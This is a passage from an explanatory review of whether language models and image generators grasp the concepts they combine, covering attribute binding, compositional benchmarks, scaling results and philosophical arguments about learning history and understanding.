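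Someone who understands a puzzle should also treat it the same way however it is described. In a 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled who sat where. But different clues can leave the same arrangements possible. For example, "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" and "Bob is in seat 2 and Cy is in seat 3" both put Ann, Bob and Cy in seats 1, 2 and 3. A model that tracks the possible arrangements should accept the same further clues after either statement. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on this test, where 1 is perfect.

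A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost track of the situation. Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk taxi network on 146 pairs of routes from the same kind of test. It failed on 94 of them, although its activity showed the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. The errors came later, when the continued routes became long or unusual. The models tested on the seating puzzles also predate reasoning models, which can write out the possible arrangements before answering.

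### From shortcuts to rules

A network can also begin with shortcuts and replace them with a rule. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to find the value of a variable in a computer program. Given the lines "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b", for example, it had to work out that c is 5. Early in training it relied on shallow cues tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that follows the assignments from line to line, whatever the variable names and values. Interventions confirmed that the network uses this mechanism.

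Millière and Buckner also report that full-scale models have become good at advanced math competition problems, which require valid step-by-step proofs. Blending old answers is a poor explanation for this, because it might produce a passable essay but would almost never produce a correct proof. Success on a new problem is therefore strong evidence that a model can recombine mathematical concepts correctly.

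Results from reasoning models are much weaker evidence about narrow generative models, because reasoning models have had training beyond text prediction, including rewards for correct answers. That training may have replaced shortcuts with rules, or taught the models to rely on rules they had already learned from text. The steps a model writes down don't settle which happened. According to Millière and Buckner, the validity of those steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and some models did better after training on steps that made no sense.

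## Whether image generators grasp what they combine

Image generators can rely on shortcuts too, but their mistakes are easier to see. A generator asked for "a red cube on a blue sphere" may draw a blue cube on a red sphere. Researchers use the term "attribute binding" for the task of keeping each property with its own object. This task bears directly on whether a generator has concepts, because anyone who has the concepts of red, blue, cube and sphere can put either colour on either shape.

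### A red cube on a blue sphere

In a survey of such failures, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, write a similar caption as a logical formula. With the colours changed to fit this example, there must be two things, c and s, such that:

Cube(c) ∧ Sphere(s) ∧ Red(c) ∧ Blue(s) ∧ On(c, s)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Because c appears in both Cube(c) and Red(c), the cube has to be the red one. A plain list of the words loses this information. Four pictures fit the list, since either object can be red and either can be on top. A generator that always drew the right objects and colors, but assigned the colors and positions at random, would be correct 25% of the time.

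"On" needs a definition too. Vatsa and colleagues draw a rectangle round each object and measure downwards from the top of the picture. If y is the position of a rectangle's top edge and h is its height, the cube is on the sphere when the two rectangles overlap horizontally and:

|y_c + h_c − y_s| < ε

This requires the cube's bottom edge to be within a small distance, ε, of the sphere's top edge. If the cube starts at pixel 40 and is 50 pixels tall, its bottom edge is at pixel 90. If the sphere's top edge is at pixel 92, the gap is 2 pixels, which is close enough if ε is 5.

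A generator has no such formula. It has a vector for each token of the caption, and attention passes these vectors to regions of the half-finished picture. The colours can be misplaced at several points in this process.

The text encoder may fail to record which colour goes with which shape. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its generator DALL-E 2 was worse than one of its earlier systems at prompts like "a red cube on top of a blue cube". OpenAI suspected that the cause was CLIP, which supplied DALL-E 2's vectors. In training, CLIP could usually match a picture with its caption without tracking which object was red, because the wrong captions were about something else.

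Attention can also apply a colour to the wrong region. The part of the picture that will become the cube should draw on "red", but its query may also match the key for "blue". At the first steps the picture is only noise, so the network has to determine the cube's position and colour at about the same time. The technique that amplifies the caption's influence then also amplifies any mistake in how the network has used the caption. The training data can matter too, since photographs probably show more balls on boxes than boxes on balls. Vatsa and colleagues argue that when a caption conflicts with what pictures usually look like, the generated image tends to follow the usual look.

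### Objects in the noise

To draw one thing on top of another, an image generator needs some kind of layout. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for one inside an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that had learned from captioned pictures without any depth measurements. They generated pictures in 15 steps and trained simple probes to predict from the network's activity which pixels belonged to the main object and how far away each part of the scene was. Nobody can measure distances in an invented scene, so they used two other AI models to estimate the right answers from the finished pictures.

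They scored the outlines of objects by their overlap:

Dice score = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of one outline + area of the other)

At the last step the probe scored 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match, while the best probe of a network with random weights scored 0.30. By the fifth step the probe already scored 0.84. It could detect the object even at the second step, when a person would have seen almost nothing but noise in the picture and a specialised program for finding objects failed.

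Chen and colleagues then tried to move the objects. They shifted an object's outline by roughly 100 pixels both vertically and horizontally in 512-pixel-wide pictures, then adjusted the network's activity during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. In the new pictures, the main object matched the shifted outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar change to the depth map reduced the typical error from 1.02 to 0.63. In one series of pictures, they used the method to move a motorbike across the scene.

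The network uses the layout that the probe detects, just as Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. But the layout is coarse. The experiment separated a main object from its background, and didn't test whether the network records which object is red or what is resting on what. A network could put two objects in the right places and still make the wrong one blue.

### A mosaic of patches

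Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how some simple generators produce new pictures without any layout. If a network reached the lowest possible loss on its training set, its best guess at the original behind a noisy picture would be an average of the training pictures, weighted by how well each one fits. As the noise fell, one training picture would fit better than the rest and dominate the average. Such a network could therefore only copy its training set, so anything new has to come from limits that keep a network from reaching that loss.

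Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, have two such limits. What they predict for a pixel depends only on a window around it, and they treat a patch the same way wherever it appears. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible strategy under these limits. It compares the noisy window around each pixel with every patch of the same size in the training pictures, and gives each patch a weight:

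weight ∝ exp(−‖noisy window − √aₜ · patch‖² ÷ 2(1 − aₜ))

Here aₜ is the number in the training formula that decreases as noise is added. The guess for the pixel is the weighted average of the patches' central pixels.

Suppose a training set has two pictures, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and the window is three by three pixels. If aₜ is 0.25 and the nine noisy pixels average 0.1, the white patch gets a weight of 0.77 and the black patch 0.23. The guess for the central pixel is 0.77 − 0.23, or 0.54. This pushes the pixel towards white, so white fits even better at the next step, and eventually the pixel turns pure white. Far away in the same picture, another pixel may turn black in the same way. The result is a pattern of black and white blobs, one of a huge number that can come from two blank training pictures.

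The theory can be checked picture by picture, because a generator's output depends on its starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks, then compared the results on small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. For the best-fitting network on each set, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. They needed to take only the window size from the trained networks, which shrinks as the picture gets clearer.

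The theory also predicts the network's mistakes. In the late steps the window is less than about five pixels wide, so part of a pair of trousers can become a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere. Starting from the same noise, the formula and the network both produced trousers with three legs.

If every image generator worked like this, it would be hard to say that any of them had a concept of trousers. But these networks had no captions and no attention, the mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For a network with attention, the formula's median fit fell to about 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only memorises. This network often seemed to turn the mosaic that the formula predicted into a sensible object.

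Later work has shown more precisely when the patches stop being enough. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited how far attention could reach across the picture in two transformer-based generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 (2024). This changed the predictions very little for much of the process, but a lot during the period when the caption (or, in the other generator, the category label) also had the most influence. In Stable Diffusion 3, that period is near the start, when the picture is almost pure noise. Their example is a golden retriever and a golden cat, whose fur can look alike up close. Nearby pixels may be enough to finish the fur, but choosing the animal takes information from the whole picture.

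Their limit on attention wasn't strict, because information can still cross the picture in several short hops. Other results support the same conclusion, however. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) compares network designs and reports that neither locality nor the statistics of the training pictures is enough to explain what diffusion models create. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch theory to models that work with discrete values. For one common kind, which hides parts of the data instead of adding noise, the two limits and the generation steps together still don't determine how the model generalises.

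### Which words should reach which pixels

Some kinds of locality help a generator combine things. In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the cube's pixels would ideally depend on "red" and the sphere's on "blue", with neither depending on the other's colour. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that a generator needs exactly this pattern of dependence when each condition controls a separate part of the picture.

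Bradley tested the idea by training networks on computer-made pictures of one to three simple objects. The networks received the locations where objects should go, and Bradley then asked for more objects than any training picture contained. A network that received the locations as marks on a grid could draw up to seven objects. Another, trained on the same pictures but given the locations as a list, never drew more than three. A third, trained on pictures with only one object's location marked, drew up to two. Bradley rebuilt this third network so that each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby locations, and after training on the same data it drew up to nine.

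The data hadn't changed, so the first failure can't have been due to missing examples. The network had fitted its training pictures in a way that didn't extend to larger numbers, and the new design made that kind of fit impossible.

Captions are harder than locations because the word "red" doesn't specify a position and "watercolour" affects every pixel. In SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley found little of the ideal pattern at the level of pixels, but found evidence of it in the network's internal features. This suggests that a large generator keeps some concepts separate internally, even when their effects overlap in the picture.

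### Three parts at 0.9 each

A generator also has to learn the parts before it can combine them. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures that each showed a large red circle, a small red circle, a large blue circle or a large red triangle. The researchers then asked for a small blue triangle, which differs from the large red circle in size, color and shape. The models learned to draw it, but late and rather suddenly. They had the shape and size roughly right after a few passes through the training data, but kept making the triangle red until about the fortieth pass.

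A combination is right only if every part of it is right. If a model gets each of three parts right 90% of the time, and the parts are independent, its success rate is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

An image generator that gets a tenth of shapes, colours and sizes wrong gets more than a quarter of the combinations of all three wrong. A red cube on a blue sphere has five parts (two shapes, two colours and a relation), so the success rate falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

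The same arithmetic can make steady learning look like a sudden breakthrough. Okawa and colleagues imagine that a model has a fixed chance, p, of learning each part at any given step. The chance that it has learned all n parts by step t is then:

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

If p is 0.1, the chance of having learned one particular part is 41% at step 5, 65% at step 10 and 88% at step 20. The chance of having learned three particular parts at those steps is 7%, 28% and 68%.

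The sudden jump depends partly on the scoring. The researchers multiplied the probabilities that their classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size. When they added scores instead, progress looked smoother. Multiplying is reasonable, because someone who asks for a small blue triangle wants all three. But the model may just have finished learning the last of these attributes, such as the colour blue, so the jump doesn't show that it suddenly gained a separate ability to combine them.

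One training set caused a failure that was harder to correct. When every small shape in it was a triangle, the models drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles. The mistake was understandable, because the training pictures fit the idea that "small" means a small triangle. But further training on new examples didn't correct it, and some of those examples made the models forget what they had learned. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed a similar weakness with real animals. It could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for an unusually coloured panda, it tended to change the lighting or the background instead.

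Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large generators. Their pictures also contained only one object each, so a colour could never end up on the wrong object.

### Missing data, or a failure to combine?

When a generator gets a combination wrong, its training data may have included too few examples of one of the parts, or it may be able to produce each part but fail to combine them. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened in a commercial generator, because developers don't publish the training data. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, separated the two causes by making their own pictures. Some showed a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. Others showed a sphere in one of ten directions from a brown sphere, or between one and ten spheres. In the main experiments, simple codes instead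 of text specified what the networks should generate, so a text encoder couldn't have caused the errors.

To study gaps in the data, the researchers included every colour, direction and number but made some of them rare. In the simplest scenes, the networks still got colours and directions right more than 90% of the time. They were almost perfect at counting with 2,000 training pictures, because they had memorised the pictures. With 10,000 or 50,000, accuracy fell sharply because they could no longer memorise them all but hadn't yet learned to count. It recovered at 100,000. Having many objects in the scene hurt accuracy more than having rare numbers in the data, and arranging the spheres on a grid made counting much easier.

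To study combination, the researchers withheld between 10 and 80 of the 100 possible pairs, such as one colour with one direction, but showed the networks each colour and each direction in other pairs. The more pairs they withheld, the worse the networks did on the missing ones, even with 100,000 pictures. The networks did best on pairs of colours, followed by counts, and worst on directions.

Networks that should have drawn purple but got it wrong tended to draw something redder or bluer, and those that got a count wrong were usually off by one. These near misses suggest that the networks had learned roughly what purple or seven is. But wrong directions were scattered all around the circle. One explanation is that the networks had learned where spheres of particular colours go, without learning that a direction can apply to any sphere.

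Jeong and colleagues conclude that current diffusion models lack a mechanism for composing several objects. That is a strong conclusion to draw mostly from networks with about 90 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. But they found some of the same problems in a larger model. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3 further, it got better at spatial relations but worse at counting, even though its loss kept falling. The loss doesn't measure the number of objects separately, so it can fall as pixel predictions improve even if counting gets worse.

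### How well the newer generators do

In 2022 the psychologists Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations between objects or people. They asked 169 people to judge the pictures, and only about 22% matched their prompts. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that its successor, DALL-E 3, did notably better but still much worse than people, especially in scenes with more than five objects and several relations.

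In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how performance falls as prompts combine more concepts. They started with one object and added colours, numbers, textures, styles and other concepts at random, and a picture counted only if it got all of them right. DALL-E 3, the best of the eight generators they tested, struggled with five added concepts. They also found that captions in LAION, a large public collection of captioned pictures, seldom combine more than three concepts, so the generators were struggling with prompts more complex than almost any in such training data.

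*Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 image generators on 1,080 prompts and checked the pictures with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. It found that newer models still have trouble with composition when a prompt mentions many things at once. All the models did worse when the prompt only implied something the picture should show. For example, a prompt for an ice cube after an hour in the sun implies that the ice has melted.

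*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent scores for well-known commercial systems. It tested four Google models, ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1. On simple prompts, the best score was 0.46 out of 1 for spatial relations and 0.61 for counting. On prompts that people had written to be difficult, the best scores were 0.26 for spatial relations and 0.43 for counting.

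The counting scores are hard to interpret because a picture earned half a mark for showing the right kind of object in the wrong number. A score of 0.61 means that between 22% and 61% of the counts were exactly right. The figure is 22% if every wrong picture still showed the right kind of object, and 61% if none did.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark's automatic scores also agree poorly with human ratings. When four people rated 500 of the pictures, the correlation was only 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a finer average of the ratings, it fell to 0.10. Two popular older benchmarks, GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, did worse on the same pictures, at −0.03 and −0.02. Averages over thousands of pictures can still be informative if the errors cancel out, but they won't if the scoring software handles one generator's style better than another's. Wu and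 colleagues had a better automatic judge, which agreed with people on 91% of questions about objects but only 73% of those about spatial relations.

Pramanik and colleagues tested systems from 2025 or earlier, so the scores can't establish the limits of the best generators of late 2026.

### Whether larger models help

Vatsa and colleagues argue that "simple scaling" cannot close the gap, partly because of the data. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks (only about 0.6% of those in one large collection contain an explicit negation), so a generator asked for a bowl of fruit without bananas may well include some. Pictures that call for more than five of something are also rare. The researchers also report that counting errors grow faster than the number of objects, at a rate that would multiply errors by 2.3 to 2.8 each time the number doubled.

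Vatsa and colleagues also argue that the parts of a prompt interfere with one another. Getting the number right may spoil the layout, for example. If a model handled negation, counting and space correctly 70% of the time each, and the three were independent, it would get all of them right 34.3% of the time. They expect a lower figure, and give 20% as an illustration, not a measurement. If such interference is common, multiplying the separate success rates overestimates how often a model will get everything right.

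Their explanation is that attention is unsuitable for discrete logic because it works with continuous quantities. This explanation is incomplete, because language models also use attention and can write valid mathematical proofs. Image generators may still do worse at discrete logic, since they usually can't write out intermediate steps. If so, the problem lies in how they use attention, and a different procedure might solve it.

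Some scores also fit the claim about scale poorly. In *Infinity and Beyond*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025) compared six open models, four of which appear in the table. The two Infinity models build a picture by predicting it at successively finer resolutions, rather than by diffusion.

| | SDXL | Flux-Dev | Infinity-2B | Infinity-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 12 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion |
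| Both objects present | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Right number of objects | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Right colour on each object | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Right position | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Complex prompts (T2I-CompBench++) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The larger Infinity model scored more than twice as high as the smaller one on position, and much higher on attaching colours to the right objects. Scaling was not supposed to fix these failures. Size alone doesn't determine the score, since Flux-Dev, the largest model in the table, scored below the smallest on position. The two Infinity models may also differ in ways other than size. Every row but the last comes from GenEval, one of the benchmarks that matched human ratings poorly, although a rise from 0.27 to 0.58 is hard to dismiss as noise.

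The last row fits the claim by Vatsa and colleagues better. On prompts that combine several demands, quadrupling the number of parameters raised the score by less than 0.02. Their claim is therefore too strong for single relations, where larger models can improve a great deal, but it might still be right about prompts that combine many. They cite evidence from 2023 and 2024 models, which have since been overtaken, and tests of those models cannot settle what scaling is unable to do.

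### Credit for the plan

Some systems have a language model plan the picture. For the cube and sphere, it might turn the caption into a list of boxes, with "red cube" in the upper one and "blue sphere" in the one below. The image network then only has to paint a red cube in one place and a blue sphere in another. If the picture is correct, the image network produced the right shapes and colours, but the language model interpreted "on". Such help can matter a lot. In Bradley's experiment, a network that received locations on a grid could draw far more objects together than any of its training images contained.

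*FormalImG*, by You, Shao and colleagues, examined whether interpreting a prompt or drawing it is the harder part of image generation. It tested generators on 4,000 instructions written as logical formulas of increasing complexity. Performance was stable mainly at low complexity and clearly declined as the formulas became more complex. Language models already handled the logical structure of the text well, so the main bottleneck was turning the text into a picture. A system's ability to follow complicated prompts therefore does not by itself show that its image network understands them, because that ability may come from a component that does no drawing.

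Yet in Spingarn and colleagues' tests with stripped captions, newer image networks often matched properties to the right objects on their own, probably using word order and which properties usually go with which objects. The usual pairings wouldn't help with a red cube and a blue sphere, because either shape can be either colour.

To find out which part of a particular system is responsible for what it gets right, someone could replace the image network and the planner in turn, keeping the other part the same each time. If a better planner corrected the relations between objects and a better image network corrected only the textures, the grasp of "on" would lie in the planner. The two parts might still understand the caption together, even if neither did alone.

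### Can a generator recognise what it draws?

People can nearly always recognise what they can draw. In 2023 Peter West and colleagues proposed that a generative model's ability to produce something, by contrast, may not depend on understanding it, and called this the "generative AI paradox". In their experiments, models often matched or beat people at producing text and pictures, but did worse than people at choosing the right output from several options or answering questions about it.

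For pictures, though, the experiments compared different systems. Midjourney drew the images, while other models, such as CLIP, chose between images or answered questions about them, so their errors aren't evidence about what Midjourney understands. The result shows that the field was better at building systems that generate images than systems that interpret them, but it doesn't show that a single network can draw things it can't recognise.

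Other researchers have tested the generator itself, by turning a diffusion model into a classifier. They add noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise several times, each time with a different caption. The caption that gives the smallest error wins:

chosen caption = the c with the lowest average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The method reuses the training loss to choose between captions. If the average error for a picture is 0.0100 with "a red cube on a blue sphere" and 0.0103 with "a blue cube on a red sphere", it chooses the first. The difference can be tiny, so the researchers average the error over many noise samples. The network needs no retraining, so the same weights generate and recognise images.

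In 2023, Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini used Imagen to classify pictures. It was competitive with CLIP, and it could tell which object had which property in tests where CLIP failed. That year, Alexander Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion was better than comparable recognition models at telling apart captions that combine things in different ways, though worse at ordinary recognition. Both results are evidence against a general split between drawing and recognising. However, a 2025 study by some of the researchers behind the experiments with withheld pairs tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on more than 30 tasks and found that success depended on conditions such as how closely the pictures resembled the generator's own.

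In this test, a person supplies the captions and a short program compares the errors, so a sceptic can fairly object that the network itself doesn't recognise anything. But the errors could favour the right caption only if the network's predictions depended on which colour goes with which shape. A generator that draws the cube blue but has a lower error for the right caption has the information and loses it while turning noise into a picture. Judging it by its drawings would then underestimate its competence.

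### Withholding cubes on spheres

A decisive experiment would need a training set in which no cube sits on a sphere. The scenes would show cubes on tables, spheres on cubes, and cups and books on spheres, so the network could learn every part of the caption "a cube on a sphere" without seeing the combination. Researchers would render millions of these scenes and train a far larger network than Jeong and colleagues used. Captions would reach the network as codes for the objects, colours and relations, so no language model could do the planning.

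They would then ask for a red cube on a blue sphere and have people judge the pictures, since automatic scores are least reliable on spatial relations. They would also test the same network as a classifier on rendered pictures of all four arrangements. Finally, they would look for where the network represents the cube's colour and swap that representation with the one for the sphere's colour. If the network has attached a reusable concept of red to the cube, the colours should swap while the shapes and layout stay the same.

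It would be very hard to describe a network as a mosaic of remembered patches if it passed all these tests as easily with cubes on spheres as with cups on spheres. If a network could pick the right caption but not draw the picture, it might only need a better way of generating images. But if swapping the colours also turned the cube into a ball, the network would have stored "red cube" as a single unit, and its success with the caption would come more from familiar pairs than from the concepts of red and cube.

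## Whether learning unlike a human counts against understanding

A child who has played with blocks can imagine a cube on top of a ball without having seen millions of pictures of cubes. Generative models learn from far more examples than people do, and from different kinds of examples. Whether these differences rule out understanding depends on how understanding relates to a learner's history.

### What a child learns from

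Children learn their first language from 100 million words or fewer. Current language models typically train on trillions, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). The model with 8 billion parameters that Morris and colleagues mention had 15 trillion tokens of training text, or very roughly 11 trillion words:

11 trillion ÷ 100 million = 110,000

A child who heard 100 million words by age 13 would need about 1.4 million years at that rate to hear as many words as the model was trained on.

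But children don't learn only from words. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that comparisons like this one undercount human experience. Each new view of a cup is another example of a cup, and the brain seems to replay experiences during rest, which gives it more practice. Evolution has also given a newborn's brain a good deal of structure, while a network starts with random weights.

Counting all this makes the models look less wasteful, but it also makes clearer what they have missed. A child drops a cup, asks for it back, gets a spoon by mistake and asks again. During next-token training, a model has no body, can't affect what it reads next and never gets a reply. Human ratings later provide something like a reply, but a score for a finished answer gives the model much less than a conversation would.

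### What people do with a word

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, list five things that people can do because they know what words mean. Most of their examples come from a family dinner:

- **Describe what is in front of them**, or understand a description, such as "That knife is dirty."
- **Choose words that express a goal**, such as "I was hoping for a butter knife."
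- **Follow a request**, for example by fetching another knife and not a spoon.
- **Understand new combinations**, such as "apartment dog".
- **Change their beliefs** when someone tells them that forks go on the left.

Lake and Murphy accept that the language models of the time captured fairly well which words are similar, but they argue that this isn't enough for any of the five. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate words on many scales and found that three dimensions summed up most of the ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and tense or relaxed. Someone could know a word's exact position on all three and still not know whether it was a noun or a verb.

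Researchers tested an object-recognition network on photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. The network had correctly identified ordinary umbrellas, but it typically ranked "umbrella" about 181st out of 1,000 labels for these pictures. Some of the labels it ranked higher were sensible, such as "tree frog", but others, such as "volcano", were not.

Lake and Murphy also gave GPT-2 phrases whose meaning goes beyond that of their parts. People think empty stores typically lose money, but they don't think this of stores or empty things in general. Lake and Murphy compared the probability GPT-2 gave "lose money" after "Empty stores" and after four alternatives, including "Crowded stores". The probability was highest after the right phrase for 7 of 15 such items, where random choices would average 3. GPT-2 also rated new saws as more likely to be rusty than ancient ones.

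These systems are long out of date. Current models can describe pictures, follow complicated instructions and use tools, so the old failures don't reveal a permanent limit. The last item on the list is still a real difference. If you tell a chatbot that forks go on the left, it can use the information for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the information is lost afterwards unless the software saves a note. A child might remember it for life. But a person with severe amnesia can understand a remark about forks and forget it within minutes, so a system that fails to learn a new belief may still have understood it.

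### Swampman

Having learned in the right way might be part of what understanding is. Or how a system learned might only be evidence of whether it understands, because the same behaviour can mean different things in systems that learned differently. Or its history might stop mattering once we know what it can do and how it works inside.

Function-based theories of content support the view that history is part of understanding. They hold that what an internal state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts pictures into numbered classes and labels one picture "class 949". We can't tell from the number what it stands for, so we look at the pictures that people put in class 949 when they prepared the training data, which show strawberries.

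In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by chance, turned a nearby dead tree into an exact copy of him. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy papers. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by the word "house", because he never learned it. Function-based theories also imply that Swampman's brain states represent nothing at first, because nothing selected them for any function.

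Many people find this hard to believe, since Swampman could give them good directions to Davidson's house. The philosopher David Papineau has replied that a theory of what representation is in the actual world doesn't have to fit our intuitions about imaginary creatures, any more than the theory that water is H₂O does. But then someone who uses this theory against language models can't rely on the intuition that such models are too strange to understand anything.

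Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history of training that shaped its internal states. Millière and Buckner count learning as a selection process that can give states a function. Function-based theories therefore require a history that selected states for carrying information about the world, but it needn't be a human history or involve a body or a childhood. Coelho Mollo and Millière tried to determine whether training on text provides such a history.

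The computer counterpart of Swampman would be a machine that filled its memory with random numbers and happened to reproduce a trained model's weights exactly. It would give the same answers as the original. If understanding requires the right history, the original might understand medicine while the copy understood nothing. Yet a patient who knew that the weights were identical would have no reason to prefer the original's advice. A more realistic case is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Chen and colleagues ask whether the small model understands less because its connection to the world is more indirect. If both models gave the same answers for the same internal reasons, the answer to that question would seem to make no practical difference.

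This doesn't refute the history requirement, because what understanding is and what makes advice reliable are different questions. But its defenders need to explain why we should care about a kind of understanding that makes no difference to anything a system does.

### What a good exam result is worth

A patient who didn't know that the random computer had the right weights would be foolish to trust it, because random weights almost never produce good medical advice. A system's history can therefore be important evidence even if it isn't part of understanding.

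Chen and colleagues mention the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States have to pass. A high score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who do well have usually learned to apply it to new cases. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but the way it learned gives less reason to think that its score reflects the same abilities.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let C mean that a candidate can apply the law to new cases, and suppose that we initially think this is 50% likely, for a student and a model alike. Candidates with the ability pass 90% of the time. Students without it pass only 10% of the time, because it is hard to get through by cramming. A model without it passes 60% of the time, because it has read so many old exams and model answers. The general rule is:

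P(C | pass) = P(pass | C) × P(C) ÷ P(pass)

The chance of passing, P(pass), includes candidates with the ability and those without it. For the student, this gives:

0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

For the model:

0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.60

The same result makes us 90% confident in the student but only 60% confident in the model. Better tests can make up the difference. Suppose that the examiners write new cases about invented laws, so that old answers help very little and a model without the ability passes only 10% of the time. If the model passes this test too, our confidence rises from 60% to 93%. A sceptic who had started at 10% would be at 14% after the ordinary exam and 60% after the new one. (The calculation assumes that luck on one test doesn't make luck on the other more likely.)

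An unusual history is therefore a reason to demand better evidence, but it doesn't make good evidence worthless. It also matters less as we find out more about how a system works. Buyers ask for a used car's service record because they can't inspect every part. If they could, the record would tell them nothing more about whether the car will run. Someone who thinks that understanding depends only on a system's present structure and abilities can say the same about a model:

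P(understands | structure and history) = P(understands | structure)

Here "structure" has to mean everything relevant about how the system works, and nobody knows that much about a large model. So we can consistently believe both that a model's history would be irrelevant if we knew everything about its internal workings, and that we should take that history into account now.

### Judging failures fairly

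The same reasoning applies when a model fails. Suppose that test-takers who lack an ability fail a test of it 90% of the time, and people who have it fail only 10% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that a person has the ability, a failure lowers our confidence to 10%. But if something unrelated to the ability makes even a capable model fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers our confidence in the model from 50% to only 40%. Anyone who discounts a model's successes because it is unlike us should also be willing to discount some of its failures.

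Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways a human-centred view can bias tests of language models. One is to overlook obstacles that stop a model from showing an ability it has. The other is to dismiss a model's method just because people would do the task differently. Someone who made the second mistake might say Claude 3.5 Haiku can't really add because it doesn't carry the 1.

Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind found that large language models, given a few worked examples in the prompt, did better than people had in earlier experiments at sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Those experiments had suggested that models were worse than people, but they overlooked that the people had received training on the task and the models had not.

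The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should put both under similar constraints. For example, vision networks sometimes confidently label pictures that look like meaningless patterns to us, but such a network has to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "a pattern that looks a bit like a baseball". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which labels a machine had chosen for pictures like these, the people did much better than chance. Lake and Murphy's umbrella test has a similar weakness, since many people would also call a frog under a leaf a frog. Lake and Murphy acknowledge this, but reply that people would still find "umbrella" more fitting than "volcano".

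Critics can also overestimate people. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", and Chen and colleagues define it as the use of biased, idealised human baselines. In a paper on whether neural networks are "unflattering mirrors", Buckner argues that we share some of the faults people find in these networks. For example, people often invent explanations for their own choices, much as Claude did when asked how it had added two numbers. To correct the bias, he recommends borrowing from research on animals, where psychologists have long had to design tests that don't favour one species.

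These arguments don't show that models understand more than critics think. A fairer test might reveal an ability that an unfair one hid, or confirm that the ability is missing. And the faults that models share with people don't excuse the ones people lack, such as explaining a rhyme scheme perfectly and then failing to rhyme.

### Mistakes that people and models share

In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards that could break it. Few people give the right answer, which is A and 7. Most do much better with a logically identical version about drinkers in a bar, where they have to check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

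Millière and Buckner report that in 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in language models. On three kinds of reasoning task, including Wason's, the models were more accurate when their knowledge of the subject agreed with the logic than when the two conflicted. The models also tended to be less confident about problems that took people longer.

These shared errors don't show that models can't reason, but they are only weak evidence that models and people reason the same way. Models may have learned the errors from text written by people who made them. Any learner might also rely on familiar content, because believable conclusions are usually true. The link with people's response times is harder to explain as imitation, since writing rarely records how long someone had to think. But the link may exist because some problems are harder for any system that relies on familiar content.

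### Two ways to draw a skull

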